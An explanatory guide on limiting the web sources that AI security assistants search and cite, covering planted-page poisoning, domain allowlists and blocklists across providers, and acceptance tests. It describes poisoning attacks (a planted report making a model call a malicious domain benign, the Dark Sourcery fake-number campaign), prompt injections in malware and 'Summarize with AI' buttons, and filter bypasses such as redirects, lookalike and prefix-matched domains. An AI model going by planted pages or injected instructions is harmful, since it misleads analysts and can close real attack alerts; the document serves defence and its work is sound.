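# Restricting the web sources that security assistants may search and cite

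## How security assistants use web pages, and how a planted page misleads them

A security assistant is an AI system that helps security staff investigate alerts, threats and vulnerabilities. Vendors often call it a copilot. Its users usually work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's networks and computers for signs of attack and decides how to respond.

The assistant has to look things up because attackers keep registering new domains and writing new malware after the training of its large language model ends. Some of what it reads is trusted threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave that comes from a source the organisation has vetted, such as a licensed feed or its own records. Other material comes from the open web, meaning pages that a general search engine can return and whose publishers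 nobody has vetted for the assistant.

Anyone, including an attacker, can publish on the open web. A planted page is a page, or text added to a page, that somebody publishes to make an assistant give a false answer. This is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting an assistant's answers by corrupting the material it reads. Some security teams respond by limiting the sites their assistant may search or cite, using either an allowlist, which names the only sites it may use, or a blocklist, which names the sites it may not. Both can reduce coverage, the share of real questions that the permitted sources can answer correctly and in time. An assistant confined to a handful of vendors' sites is harder to poison, but it will often have no information about a domain that first appeared that day.

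Reading and summarising outside material is among the tasks that security staff most willingly delegate to language models. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with some experience of language models. Almost all found the models helpful for summarising threat intelligence, while a majority would not trust them with core decisions such as detecting or analysing an incident. These tasks are less separate than they sound, because when nobody in the organisation recognises a domain, a summary of what the web has on it largely determines the verdict.

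### From question to cited answer

Suppose an analyst sees in the logs that a dozen office laptops have been contacting `updates-winsecure[.]com` and asks the assistant whether the domain is malicious. (Security staff add the brackets so that nobody clicks the address by accident.)

The model first turns the question into search queries, perhaps the bare domain name and then the name with "malware". The search engine returns a ranked list of links, each with a snippet, a short extract that shows what the page is about. The assistant then opens some of the links and reads their text, a step called page retrieval. Finally, the model uses the question and everything it has collected to write an answer with citations. A snippet can contain a false claim, so a planted page may shape the answer even if the assistant never opens it.

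*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified model of the selection step. Given a query *q* and a collection of documents *D*, the system scores each document *d* by its similarity to the query, sim(*q*, *d*), and keeps the *k* highest scorers as the context *C*. The output is *y* = LLM(*q* ⊕ *C*), where ⊕ means joining the texts end to end. An attacker adds documents to *D* and succeeds when at least *M* of them get into *C*, where *M* is the number needed to change the answer. The score does not depend on whether *d* is true or who wrote it. Web search engines also weigh other signals, such as links from other sites, so the formula probably makes an attack look easier than it is on the live web. But those signals make little difference when the query is a string of characters that appears on only one page, because that page has little competition.

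Many assistants repeat this loop. SEO Day's *13 words can manipulate deep-research AI agents* reports that research tools often run many related searches per request, and that the same user-written pages turn up in several of them. One planted text therefore has several chances to reach the assistant. Jia and colleagues add that a false document read early can steer later searches. If an assistant reads that the domain belongs to a browser extension, it may look up the extension next and never search for malware.

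### A planted report about an unfamiliar domain

The domain in the example comes from a test that Jia and colleagues ran at the University of Texas at Austin. They wrote a blog post of the kind an attacker might publish before a campaign, under the name of an invented security chief at an invented firm, ExampleSec. The post acknowledges that several detection platforms have flagged the domain but claims that these are false alarms. As evidence, it says that network captures match ordinary traffic from a content delivery network, a shared server system used to deliver software updates, and that the certificates are in order. It also says that VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses against dozens of security products, shows 0 detections out of 98. The post concludes that the domain is a harmless update server for a browser extension, and it advises readers to suppress alerts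 about it and add an exception to their log-monitoring system.

The researchers added this post to a collection of about 300 excerpts from vendors' reports, news stories and Wikipedia, then asked a language model about the domain. The model answered that the domain was benign. It cited three statements as "collectively" supporting this, but all three came from the one post. When the researchers supplied a credibility score for each source, the model correctly replied that it did not know.

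Some of the post's evidence could be accurate. A domain that an attacker has registered but not yet used will normally have no detections on VirusTotal, so a reader who checks that figure will find it correct, even though it doesn't show what the domain is for. Jia and colleagues did not expect any genuine document to mention a brand-new domain, so even a search that works as intended puts the planted post at the top.

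On familiar subjects, an attacker has to plant more false passages than there are true ones. For each of five questions about known hacking groups, the same researchers planted ten false passages, claiming for instance that Cozy Bear, a Russian group, was Chinese. These passages scored high on similarity to the questions, and for one question the system retrieved only false ones.

The researchers call these cases illustrative, since five questions and 300 excerpts are too few for statistics. They also placed the posts in the collection by hand, so the test skips what may be a real attacker's hardest step, getting a search engine to return the page. Publishing a planted post also carries some risk, because an experienced analyst who found an unknown firm vouching for a domain that nobody else had mentioned might well become more suspicious. But if an assistant condenses the post to "a security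 vendor's analysis found the domain benign", it leaves out the details that would have made the analyst suspicious.

There appears to be no public account of planted threat research misleading a security assistant in real use. It may not have happened, or it may be rare. It would also be hard to notice, because somebody would have to reopen a closed alert and trace the mistake back to a web page.

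### What a false answer changes

The most direct harm is that an alert about a real attack gets closed. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes a system in which a language model ends each investigation by labelling the alert benign, malicious or uncertain. Its instructions reserve "benign" and "malicious" for high-confidence cases, and an uncertain verdict can come with a recommendation to investigate further. The verdict for `updates-winsecure[.]com` should be uncertain. The planted report raises the model's confidence enough for a benign verdict, and the laptops keep contacting the attacker's server. If the team also follows the advice to write an exception, the log system stops raising alerts about later connections to the domain.

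A false page can also lead a team to apply the wrong fix. Jia and colleagues note that an attacker can insert poisoned mitigation advice into open intelligence feeds, which could cause serious misconfiguration. The risk is greatest for people working outside their expertise, which is also when an assistant is most useful. One practitioner told Thurner and colleagues about a Cisco wireless controller log that was impossible to read because its format was so unfamiliar. Giving the model the device's documentation solved the problem. The practitioner would have had little chance of noticing if that documentation had been a planted page with one altered setting.

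A planted report can also falsely accuse an innocent party. For example, it can describe a software supplier's genuine update server as attack infrastructure. If the security team blocks that server, the team's machines stop receiving patches from it. Practitioners in the interviews were already worried that wrong output would interrupt legitimate business. One manager described a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, even though no attacker was involved.

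Some of these errors are easier to discover than others. An analyst in the same study argued that locking an account by mistake matters little, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. That is fair when the locked-out user complains, but an alert closed too soon prompts no complaint. The practitioners' worries had also shifted, from the false alarms that fill their days to the attacks they might miss by relying too heavily on a model.

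### False facts and hidden instructions

The ExampleSec post relies on its claims being taken as true. In prompt injection, an attacker instead writes text addressed to the model, hoping it will treat the text as an instruction and do something its user never asked for.

In 2026, both a hacking group and commercial companies were reported to have planted instructions for AI tools. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a hacking group that put a prompt about nuclear weapons inside a malicious script to interfere with any AI tool that analysed the code. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one of these buttons sends the assistant a prompt that tells it to remember the company as a trusted source.

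Neither attack arrives through a search result, so a list of permitted search sites would not have stopped them. A source limit does help when an attacker puts the instruction in a web page, because an assistant that never reads the page is not exposed to its commands or its claims. The other defences against prompt injection do much less about false facts. A filter for hidden text or commands to the model does not flag a page that reads as an ordinary report. The closest the ExampleSec post comes to a command is its advice to suppress alerts, which honest vendors also give. A model that ignored every instruction in the pages it read could still have called the domain benign.

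Evidence from outside security suggests that plain false claims on a website can get into AI answers. CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that researchers at the company Lasso Security did this with an invented medical claim, with a success rate that reached 98% in some cases. They used a normal-looking website and ordinary techniques for making content prominent, without hidden code or prompt injection. The claim had to get from a website into the answers, which is part of what the Texas test left out. Careful reading is not a sure defence either. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people, whatever their background, could not tell machine-written threat intelligence from genuine reports.

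### The Dark Sourcery campaign

Criminals already plant false facts for AI systems on a large scale, though the known victims are consumers. In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, published a study of an operation called Dark Sourcery. According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), hacker groups post fake customer-support numbers for well-known companies so that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries will repeat them. Someone who asks how to cancel a flight gets a fake number and reaches a professional-sounding call centre, which helps with the request but charges far more than the airline would.

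The operation runs automatically and adds thousands of posts a day. The attackers write the phone numbers with emojis and unusual Unicode characters, which get past the host sites' filters but which AI systems still read as digits. Many of the posts are on government and university websites. Removing the posts achieves little, because AI systems keep reading the copies in web archives.

The researchers detected active attacks on 374 brands, among them Lufthansa, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. That figure measures the attackers' effort, not how often a chatbot repeats a false number. The researchers sent OpenAI documented examples, but OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Google replied that its reward programme for reported vulnerabilities does not cover misleading AI output.

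Other investigators have found much the same scheme. The security company Aurascape had earlier traced fake airline phone numbers to hacked government and university sites, WordPress blogs, YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews, and it stressed that the attackers used no prompt injection. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* describes an AI summary that took a scammer's number from planted PDF files and showed it alongside genuine advice to people trying to report a fraud.

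A security assistant that searches the open web is exposed to the same method, and it may have no official source to check against. A careful system can find and prefer Lufthansa's real telephone number because the airline publishes it, but there is no official page about `updates-winsecure[.]com`.

### What a web address reveals about the author

The posts on government and university sites show why a list of good sites is harder to write than it looks. Most source limits work on web addresses, and an address has parts that different people may control. Take one from Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*:

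`sites[.]google[.]com/view/wells-fargologins/home`

The domain, `google[.]com`, is the name that Google registered. The subdomain, `sites`, is a division of that domain that Google set up for its free website service. Everything from the first slash onwards is the path, which points to one page on the service. Google controls the domain and the subdomain, but a fraudster made the page, which copies the login screen of the bank Wells Fargo. The AI search engine Perplexity recommended the page to a user who had asked where to log in.

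An allowlist entry for `google[.]com` that included its subdomains would therefore admit the fake bank along with Google's own security reports. Pages to which ordinary account holders can add text, such as forum threads and wiki articles, raise the same problem. Even the full address of such a page does not identify the author, because a stranger may have added a paragraph yesterday.

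## Enforcing a source restriction in search and page retrieval

A team can limit an assistant's web sources by putting an instruction in the prompt, filtering the search tool, filtering page retrieval, restricting network connections, applying a setting across the organisation, or replacing web search with a private index of approved pages. Software enforces all of these except the prompt instruction, which relies on the model to comply. Each method still leaves some way for a planted page to reach the assistant, so a team will usually need more than one.

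### Instructions in the prompt

The easiest limit to write is a sentence in the assistant's standing instructions, such as "use only government sites and established security vendors". The model will often follow it, but nothing forces it to. Anthropic tells administrators of its government product that organisation instructions guide Claude's responses but "are not an enforced restriction". The model also has to judge whether ExampleSec, the invented firm behind the planted report on `updates-winsecure[.]com`, is an established vendor, and it does so after it has already read the report.

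A tool setting doesn't depend on the model's judgement. In OpenAI's agent configuration, for example, leaving out the web search tool turns search off, and a prompt that asks for a search does not turn it back on. Instructions are still useful for things no filter can express, such as how to answer when a search finds nothing.

### Filters on search and page retrieval

A search filter is a list of domains attached to the search tool. Anthropic's *Server tools* describes two fields for this, `allowed_domains` and `blocked_domains`. Because the filter is set on the tool rather than on a single query, it should also cover the follow-up searches a model makes as it reads. OpenAI's *Web search* recommends this kind of repeated searching for questions that need several sources. If ExampleSec is not on the allowlist, search should not give the model its post or a snippet from it.

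But an assistant can get an address without searching. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of its page-retrieval guide, explains that Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether in the user's messages, earlier search or retrieval results, or the output of the customer's own tools. This stops Claude from opening addresses it made up, but an attacker can still supply one. Suppose the alert concerns a phishing email that links to the ExampleSec post. Once the log tool passes the email's text to the assistant, the assistant can open the link.

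A retrieval filter blocks that route. A setting called `url_sources` can also stop Claude from opening addresses that appear only in the output of the customer's tools. But a retrieval filter alone does not restrict search, so an assistant that cannot open the ExampleSec post may still receive a snippet with the claim of 0 detections out of 98.

Neither filter helps when the false text is on a permitted domain, and neither affects what the model learned in training.

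### Network rules

A network rule lists the hosts, or named machines, that a computer may contact. Whether the rule restricts the assistant depends on where the web tools run.

Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* explains how search and page retrieval differ in a version of its Claude Desktop app that companies connect to a model provider of their choice. Search normally runs on the provider's servers, and the results come back over the same connection as the model's answers, so the app's list of allowed hosts doesn't affect them. Page retrieval runs on the employee's computer, and the app checks each address against the list before sending the request. The list also covers commands such as `curl`, which the model could use to download a page without using the retrieval tool.

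Companies that build their own assistant usually call the model through an API. With Anthropic's API, page retrieval runs on Anthropic's servers too. Only the connection to Anthropic passes through the company's firewall, so blocking ExampleSec's site there does not stop Claude from reading it.

### Organisation-wide settings

An organisation-wide setting restricts sources even when a developer forgets the filter. In the September 2025 version of its search guide, Anthropic says that a list in an individual request can narrow the organisation's list but cannot extend it, and that a conflicting request returns an error. Its newer retrieval guide still lists the organisation's settings as one reason for refusing an address. The setting does not apply to another provider's model or to a search service that a developer connects separately.

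Some organisation-wide controls only switch the web on or off. A policy for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, lets administrators disable web search for everyone or for chosen groups. They can also disable it in "Work mode", where Copilot draws on the organisation's files, and leave it on in "Web mode". If nobody sets the policy, web search is generally available, except in Microsoft's cloud for US government customers, where it is off. Disabling web search keeps every planted page out of the results, but the assistant also loses all other information from the web.

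### A private index

A private index replaces the public search engine with a search over pages the team has approved, so a planted post cannot appear unless someone adds it to the index. Claude Desktop can send its searches to a server that the team's company runs. According to Anthropic, the server must return titles, addresses and snippets within 15 seconds, and the app uses at most 10 results and cuts each snippet to 600 characters.

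The drawback is that a new page is missing until somebody adds it, and a bad page that gets through approval stays until somebody removes it. Also, if the assistant follows a result's address to the live page, the text may have changed since the team approved it. Storing copies on an internal host and allowing retrieval only from that host would avoid this.

The company's server could also pass queries to a commercial search engine and drop results from unlisted sites. That would keep the index up to date and let the team write rules that a provider's own filter doesn't support, but the team would have to maintain the filtering code.

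### How the providers' filters differ

The table below relies on the providers' own documentation. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, through which Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. The Google entry comes from Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* and applies to CX Agent Studio, a product for building customer-service agents. Its limits may not hold for other Google products. The last entry describes a feature that Microsoft announced in July 2026 (*MC1411435*, 2026) and withdrew in August.

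| Product | Lists | Maximum entries | Subdomains and paths | When rules conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic API | Allowlist or blocklist, not both in one request | No stated number; a very long list can make the search fail | An entry covers its subdomains. Paths work in search but never match in page retrieval | Sending both lists causes an error. A request can only narrow the organisation's list |
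| OpenAI, direct | Allowlist; developers also use a blocklist | 100 allowed domains | OpenAI's example names `python.org` and `docs.python.org` separately | Test before combining lists |
| OpenAI through Azure | Allowlist and blocklist, together if wanted | 100 allowed | An entry covers its subdomains | No stated order; test before combining lists |
| Google Cloud CX Agent Studio | "Excluded" and "preferred" domains, plus individual pages to read | 2,000 excluded, 20 preferred, 20 pages | Individual pages can have paths | Exclusion wins, then individual pages, then preferred domains |
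| Microsoft 365 Copilot (withdrawn August 2026) | Blocklist only | 1,000 | A field in the upload file includes subpages | No allowlist to conflict with |

Third-party documentation is an unreliable source for these limits. The manual for ellmer, a tidyverse package for the R programming language, lists a maximum of 20 allowed domains for OpenAI, but OpenAI and Microsoft both list 100. The lower figure may come from an earlier version of the tool.

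When outsiders can edit one section of a trusted site, a team may want to allow `vendor.example` and block `forum.vendor.example`. Anthropic's API and the version of Claude that Google Cloud serves don't accept an allowlist and a blocklist together, so the team has to list each subdomain it wants. A team can send both lists through Azure, but Microsoft's example doesn't show what happens when they overlap. It allows five medical sites and blocks Reddit and English Wikipedia, neither of which falls under an allowed entry.

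Google Cloud defines preferred domains as those to which the tool restricts its results, rather than those it ranks higher. Individually listed pages take precedence, so the agent reads them even if their domains are not on the preferred list. Google also lets a developer supply page addresses through the agent's instructions, so anyone who can edit those instructions may be able to add sources.

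A documented filter can also let blocked domains through. *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases, although the developer had used the right tool and stayed under 100 entries. This was one user's test of a blocklist on one model, and it gives no failure rate for allowlists, but it is a good reason for a team to run its own tests.

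### Microsoft 365 Copilot's domain exclusion

Microsoft's Domain Exclusion feature let administrators name up to 1,000 domains that Copilot must not use as web sources. It was off by default. The system engineer Tobias Asböck describes the procedure in Topedia's *Domain Exclusion for Web grounding in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An administrator listed the domains in a spreadsheet file and uploaded it with a script, which required a Search Administrator or Global Administrator role and an Azure subscription. Asböck ran a prompt whose answer drew on an unwanted site, uploaded the list, and ran the prompt again. The site no longer appeared in the answer, and in Copilot Chat the change took effect in about a minute.

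By 12 August Microsoft had withdrawn the feature. Petri's *Microsoft Rolls Back Domain Exclusion for Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the company gave no detailed reason and said it was "actively evaluating next steps". On 1 September Microsoft changed its product roadmap entry, *RM503144* (2025), to "Rolling out", with general availability that month. There appears to be no public confirmation that the feature came back, so administrators should test it in their own organisation before relying on it.

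Petri reports that some administrators had told Microsoft they wanted an allowlist instead. They have a strong case when it comes to planted pages, because a blocklist only works against sites the team already knows are bad, and an attacker can publish the next false report on a newly registered domain. Domain Exclusion could have kept ExampleSec out of answers only after somebody had noticed it.

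There is no sign that the Microsoft 365 exclusion list was extended to Security Copilot, Microsoft's separate assistant for security teams. Microsoft's announcement lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat and "web grounding scenarios". The last phrase is vague, but the roadmap entry names only the first two products. Security Copilot has its own web plugin, and it is safer for a security team to assume that the exclusion list does not affect that plugin.

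### A configuration for the running example

Suppose the team has built its assistant on Anthropic's API and wants it to look up `updates-winsecure[.]com` using three publishers. The names below are placeholders for a government agency, a security vendor, and a large technology company whose research blog is part of a larger site.

```json
{
  "tools": [
    {
      "type": "web_search_20250305",
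      "name": "web_search",
      "max_uses": 5,
      "allowed_domains": [
        "agency.example",
        "research.vendor.example",
        "bigtech.example/security-blog"
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "web_fetch_20250910",
      "name": "web_fetch",
      "max_uses": 5,
      "allowed_domains": [
        "agency.example",
        "research.vendor.example"
      ],
      "url_sources": {
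        "client_tool_results": { "type": "none" }
      },
      "citations": { "enabled": true }
    }
  ]
}
```

The first block filters search and the second filters page retrieval. The technology company is missing from the second list because entries with paths never match there. As a result, the assistant can use search results from the company's blog but cannot open its posts. Adding `bigtech.example` without a path would let the assistant open them, but it would also allow every other part of the site, including any forum. The same rule is more harmful on a retrieval blocklist, where an entry with a path would block nothing. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide listed paths as supported for retrieval, so old configurations are worth checking.

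The `url_sources` setting keeps the assistant from following links that appear only in alerts and emails. The `citations` setting turns on citations, which Anthropic leaves off by default for retrieved pages.

When the analyst asks about the domain, Claude searches the three publishers. If none has written about it, the search returns an empty list rather than an error, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*. The restriction keeps the planted post out but leaves the model without evidence, so the team adds an instruction that if no permitted page mentions the domain, the model should say so and give the verdict "uncertain". The team's own software can also read the empty list, so it can enforce this by refusing to record a benign verdict when neither the search nor the team's trusted intelligence returned anything.

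### Mistakes that leave a way through

The most common mistake is probably to filter search but not page retrieval. Anthropic's *Tools* describes a ready-made set of agent tools in which web search, page retrieval and a command line are all on by default. Search and retrieval are configured separately, so a domain list set for one does not apply to the other. The Azure version of OpenAI's tool both searches and opens pages. Microsoft describes its domain filter as limiting search results, so a team should test whether it also applies to pages that the model opens.

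Redirects can also bypass the list. A redirect is a web server's reply that sends the visitor to a different address. If the software checks only the first address, a link on a permitted site can lead to an unlisted one. According to Anthropic, Claude Desktop also checks redirect targets, but other tools, including those a team writes itself, may not.

Domain names can also look alike but contain different characters. Anthropic gives the example of `amazon.com` with a Cyrillic letter in place of the first "a". An allowlist that compares names correctly rejects the fake because its characters differ from those in the genuine entry. The fake can still get through if an administrator copies it into the list, or if two pieces of software convert unusual characters differently. A blocklist lets the fake through because it doesn't match the blocked name. Anthropic advises using plain ASCII names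 where possible and testing the filter with lookalikes.

Some software has trusted any address that begins with a trusted domain name. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-24052* describes this flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. An attacker could register a domain and have `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` accepted as `modelcontextprotocol.io`. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111. Corgea's *Apify Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* reports the same error in a tool that fetches documentation for language models. The error let arbitrary web content reach the model.

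A correct check compares the end of the hostname, which identifies the domain's owner. For a host *h* and a permitted domain *d*, the software should accept *h* only if *h* = *d* or *h* ends with "." followed by *d*. Without the dot, `notvendor.example` would match `vendor.example`.

Copying one domain list into several products can also cause problems. In Anthropic's API, `vendor.example` covers its subdomains, and `*.vendor.example` is invalid. In Claude Desktop's network list, `*.vendor.example` is valid but covers only the subdomains, so `vendor.example` needs its own entry. The government version ignores `*.gov`, and Anthropic tells administrators to list each agency's domain instead, with a limit of 200 entries in the list.

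The assistant may also have a second search tool. Many products let administrators add connectors, which link the model to outside services, and one of those services may search the web. The network list in Anthropic's government product does not cover connectors or web search. Cassidy, which sells a platform for building AI agents, says its network controls likewise apply to code that an agent runs, not to the agent's web search, page retrieval or connectors. Before trusting any filter, a team should list every tool that can bring outside text into the conversation.

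### Acceptance tests

To test a source restriction, the team needs a page that the assistant would find without it. The team can publish a harmless page on an unlisted domain that it owns, containing an invented fact such as "the Heron-4417 printer uses port 9931", and wait for search engines to index it. The team should first run the test without the restriction. If the assistant can't find the page then, a later failure to find it isn't evidence that the restriction works.

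The team then turns the restriction on and runs these tests:

1. Ask which port the Heron-4417 uses. No unlisted domain should appear among the sources that the assistant consulted. Checking the citations is not enough, since a model can read a page without citing it. Through Azure, a developer can request the full list of consulted sources with the setting `web_search_call.action.sources`.
2. Paste the page's address into the chat and ask for a summary, then repeat the test with the address inside a mock alert. With Anthropic's API, the error `url_not_allowed` can show that the domain filter refused the page, although the same code covers other blocks, such as a site's own rules for automated visitors. The error `url_not_in_prior_context` means that the request failed for a different reason and the domain filter remains untested.
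3. Put a redirect on a permitted test host and point it at the unlisted page. The assistant should not receive the text.
4. Try a subdomain, a path, a lookalike name, and a name that merely begins with a permitted one. The result should match the rule that the team meant to write.
5. Ask the assistant to get the page with each of its other tools, including connectors and the command line.
6. Tell the assistant that the restriction no longer applies and repeat the first two tests. If the outcome changes, the limit was only an instruction.

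A few clean runs are weak evidence that a filter works, because it may fail only occasionally. If a filter leaks at the rate in the OpenAI forum post, 13 in 213 or about 6%, and the leaks are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − 0.061)^*n*. For ten runs that is 53%, so a team would miss the problem more often than not. The chance falls below 5% only after 48 runs. Leaks may also cluster around particular questions or sites, which would make repeating one prompt 48 times a much weaker test than asking 48 different questions.

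Changes to settings can take time to apply in an open conversation, and Cassidy advises starting a new chat before checking a change to its network controls. The tests are worth repeating whenever the provider releases a new version of the tool.

The last test covers a question that no permitted page answers. The analyst asks about a newly registered domain that the team controls and that nobody has written about. In a good answer, the assistant states that the permitted sources contain nothing on the domain, gives the verdict "uncertain", and suggests a next step, such as examining what the laptops sent to it. The assistant fails if it calls the domain benign because it found no reports of malice, or if it guesses and cites an unrelated page.

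The team should run this test again with a search that fails, which can happen when the domain list is too long. Anthropic's API reports the failure inside a response that is otherwise marked as successful, so software that checks only the overall status will treat it as an ordinary search. The analyst needs to know whether the search ran, because finding nothing from three publishers is weak evidence about the domain being investigated, and a failed search provides no evidence.

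## Building and maintaining a list of trusted publishers

The configuration for looking up `updates-winsecure[.]com` named three placeholder publishers. A team should choose real ones by starting from the questions its analysts ask rather than from the security companies it has heard of. Well-known companies tend to write about the same attacks, so a team could list many of them and still find nothing about the software that runs its own factory or payroll.

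### From analysts' questions to list entries

1. Collect the questions. A few hundred from recent tickets and the assistant's logs should show which kinds recur, such as "which version fixes this flaw?" or "who uses this malware?"
2. For each kind, work out who is in a position to know the answer. A software maker has the source code. A government agency receives incident reports, a security company sees attacks on its customers, and a researcher may have taken the malware apart.
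3. Record the exact domains and paths where that publisher posts those answers. Copy them from the product's manual, a contract or an official directory, because a web search can return a lookalike.
4. Assign an owner, preferably somebody who reads the source for work and would notice if it changed.
5. Set a review date.

A finished entry might look like this:

```yaml
publisher: Red Hat
addresses: [security.access.redhat.com]
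may_support: affected and fixed versions of Red Hat products
needs_another_source_for: severity
address_copied_from: CVE Program's list of partners
owner: Linux platform lead
review_on: 2027-03-01
```

Asking who is in a position to know would have excluded ExampleSec even if it had been a real company. The developer of the browser extension mentioned in ExampleSec's post knows whether the domain really delivers updates, but an outside firm can only observe the traffic, and a malicious server can imitate update traffic. The page to look for is therefore a statement on the developer's own site. If the post is too vague to identify the developer, that is a reason to distrust it.

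### Trust by kind of claim

When somebody reveals a flaw in the company's firewall, no single publisher is the best source for everything the analyst needs to know: which versions have the flaw, which release fixes it, how severe it is, and whether attackers are using it.

The firewall's maker is the best source on which versions have the flaw, because it knows what code went into each release. It has a conflict of interest on severity, since a high score alarms customers. It also has some say in whether the flaw officially counts as a vulnerability. The CVE Program issues the CVE numbers that security staff use to identify publicly known vulnerabilities. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first decision to the organisation whose remit fits the flaw best, which is often the maker. If the flaw is not yet public and the maker decides that it is not a vulnerability,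 whoever asked for a number has to open a dispute. If the flaw is already public and the maker declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising body decides.

A product's maker has an incentive to make a flaw sound less serious, while a company that sells protection against attacks has an incentive to make it sound worse. An assistant asked about severity should therefore give the maker's score alongside one from somebody who sells neither the product nor the protection. Neither score reflects how the user's company has set up its firewall.

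Government agencies are strong sources on exploitation, but mainly for confirming that it has happened. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. To be listed, a vulnerability needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Attackers can exploit a vulnerability for days before it meets all three criteria, so its absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

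Government data can also fall behind because work piles up. Greenbone, a German maker of vulnerability scanners, reports that the US National Vulnerability Database began adding far fewer severity scores and product identifiers to CVE records on 12 February 2024. Greenbone had a commercial reason to stress the problem, because it was presenting its own product as resilient to it. Still, an assistant that relied on the database for an independent score would often have found none.

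### What existing lists of verified publishers check

The security field already has several verified-publisher lists, which name organisations whose identity or role an outside body has checked. It also has a "trusted provider" label that sounds similar but works differently. Neither the lists nor the label certifies that every statement an organisation publishes is true.

| List or label | What it verifies | Who does the checking | What nobody checks |
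| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE Numbering Authorities | Role: the organisation may assign CVE numbers for a defined set of products or findings | The CVE Program | Each statement in a record |
| CSAF trusted provider | Signature: the advisory is unchanged since the holder of a key signed it | The reader's own software | Who the publisher is, and whether the advisory is right |
| Membership lists of incident response teams | Identity, and in some schemes working practices | Existing members or the scheme's staff | The team's bulletins |
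| `.gov` domains | Identity: the holder is a US government organisation | CISA | What appears on the site |

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation that may assign CVE numbers and publish the matching records. Software makers, researchers, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties can become CNAs. Open-source projects can too, and *OpenSSF introduces guide to becoming a CVE Numbering Authority* (Larson and Manion, 2023) presents a guide that draws mainly on the experience of the Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language.

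Each CNA has a scope, such as "Supplier X's products only", which the CVE Program approves and publishes in its list of partners. A team can use this list to build an allowlist because it links each organisation to the products it can speak for. A maker that is a CNA must also publish its vulnerability information where readers can see it without logging in. The CVE Program publishes that address too, so a team can copy it.

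Becoming a CNA is not hard. According to NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, CNAs pay no fee and sign no contract, and the requirements are "nominal" compared with similar arrangements. NIST adds that most CNAs are vendors or other experienced organisations. Under the rules, a CNA that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should issue a CVE number anyway, so that people can at least discuss the issue. A CVE record therefore shows that an authorised organisation thought a flaw plausible, but it does not prove that the flaw exists.

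The Common Security Advisory Framework, or CSAF, is a format for security advisories that software can read. OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework Version 2.1* (2026), a draft from the standards body OASIS, sets out the conditions for a "trusted provider". Besides meeting the ordinary requirements for distributing advisories, the publisher must supply three things:

- a hash for each advisory, which is a short code that changes if the file changes
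- a digital signature for each advisory
- the public key that readers need to check the signatures

The name "trusted provider" suggests more assurance than the role gives, because the conditions are technical and the publisher declares its own role in a file on its own website. OASIS notes that suppliers can use the roles in advertising. An attacker could set up ExampleSec as a trusted provider by generating a key and signing false advisories with it. Organisations called aggregators copy advisories from many publishers to one place, but they choose the publishers by their own rules. An aggregator's signature confirms only that nobody has modified the document since the aggregator downloaded it.

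Signatures protect against somebody who alters a genuine advisory on a server or in a copy. Red Hat's *CSAF VEX documents now generally available* describes a signature file and a hash for every advisory the company publishes in that format. But a publisher may keep its key on the same website as its advisories, and an attacker who takes over the site could then replace both. A team that had saved the key's fingerprint beforehand would notice the change.

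An assistant that reads advisories through an ordinary search tool probably gets none of this protection, because such tools return a page's text and do not normally check a separate signature file. The team can instead have its own software download the advisories, check their signatures before any further processing, as OASIS requires, and add the files to a private index.

Incident response teams have their own directories. FIRST is an international association of these teams, and existing members sponsor new applicants. Trusted Introducer, a service that began in Europe, lists teams and accredits those that document how they work. These directories are a good place to find a national team's genuine address when nobody on staff reads the country's language. Membership does not mean anyone has reviewed a team's bulletins.

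CISA verifies the identity of everyone who requests a `.gov` domain and checks that their organisation is eligible. CISA's *Eligibility for .gov domains* lists towns, school districts and tribal governments as eligible, as well as federal agencies. A senior official must approve each request, though CISA typically does not contact that official. After registration, CISA generally does not review or audit how organisations use their domains, although its *Requirements for operating a .gov domain* bans malware and open redirects, which are links that an outsider can use to send visitors to any address.

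The Dark Sourcery campaign put many of its fake phone numbers on government websites, so a team that wants CISA and NIST should list those two agencies' hosts rather than allow all of `.gov`. The `.gov` suffix also excludes agencies outside the United States, such as CERT-Bund, Germany's federal computer emergency response team, which publishes under an ordinary `.de` name.

### Ratings of news publishers

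News ratings are based on a publisher's general practices. Journalists at NewsGuard, a US company, have scored more than 36,000 sources on nine criteria of basic journalistic practice. In June, NewsGuard launched a news chatbot that draws only on the 12,000 sources the company rates as reliable, including some sites with a single author (NewsGuard, 2026). This allowlist is far larger than a security team needs.

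The Journalism Trust Initiative, which Reporters Without Borders started, relies more on publishers. A news organisation first assesses itself against a standard for transparency, independence and ethics, and can then choose an outside audit. The initiative reports that 2,600 news organisations in 135 countries take part, but an organisation can take part without having passed an audit.

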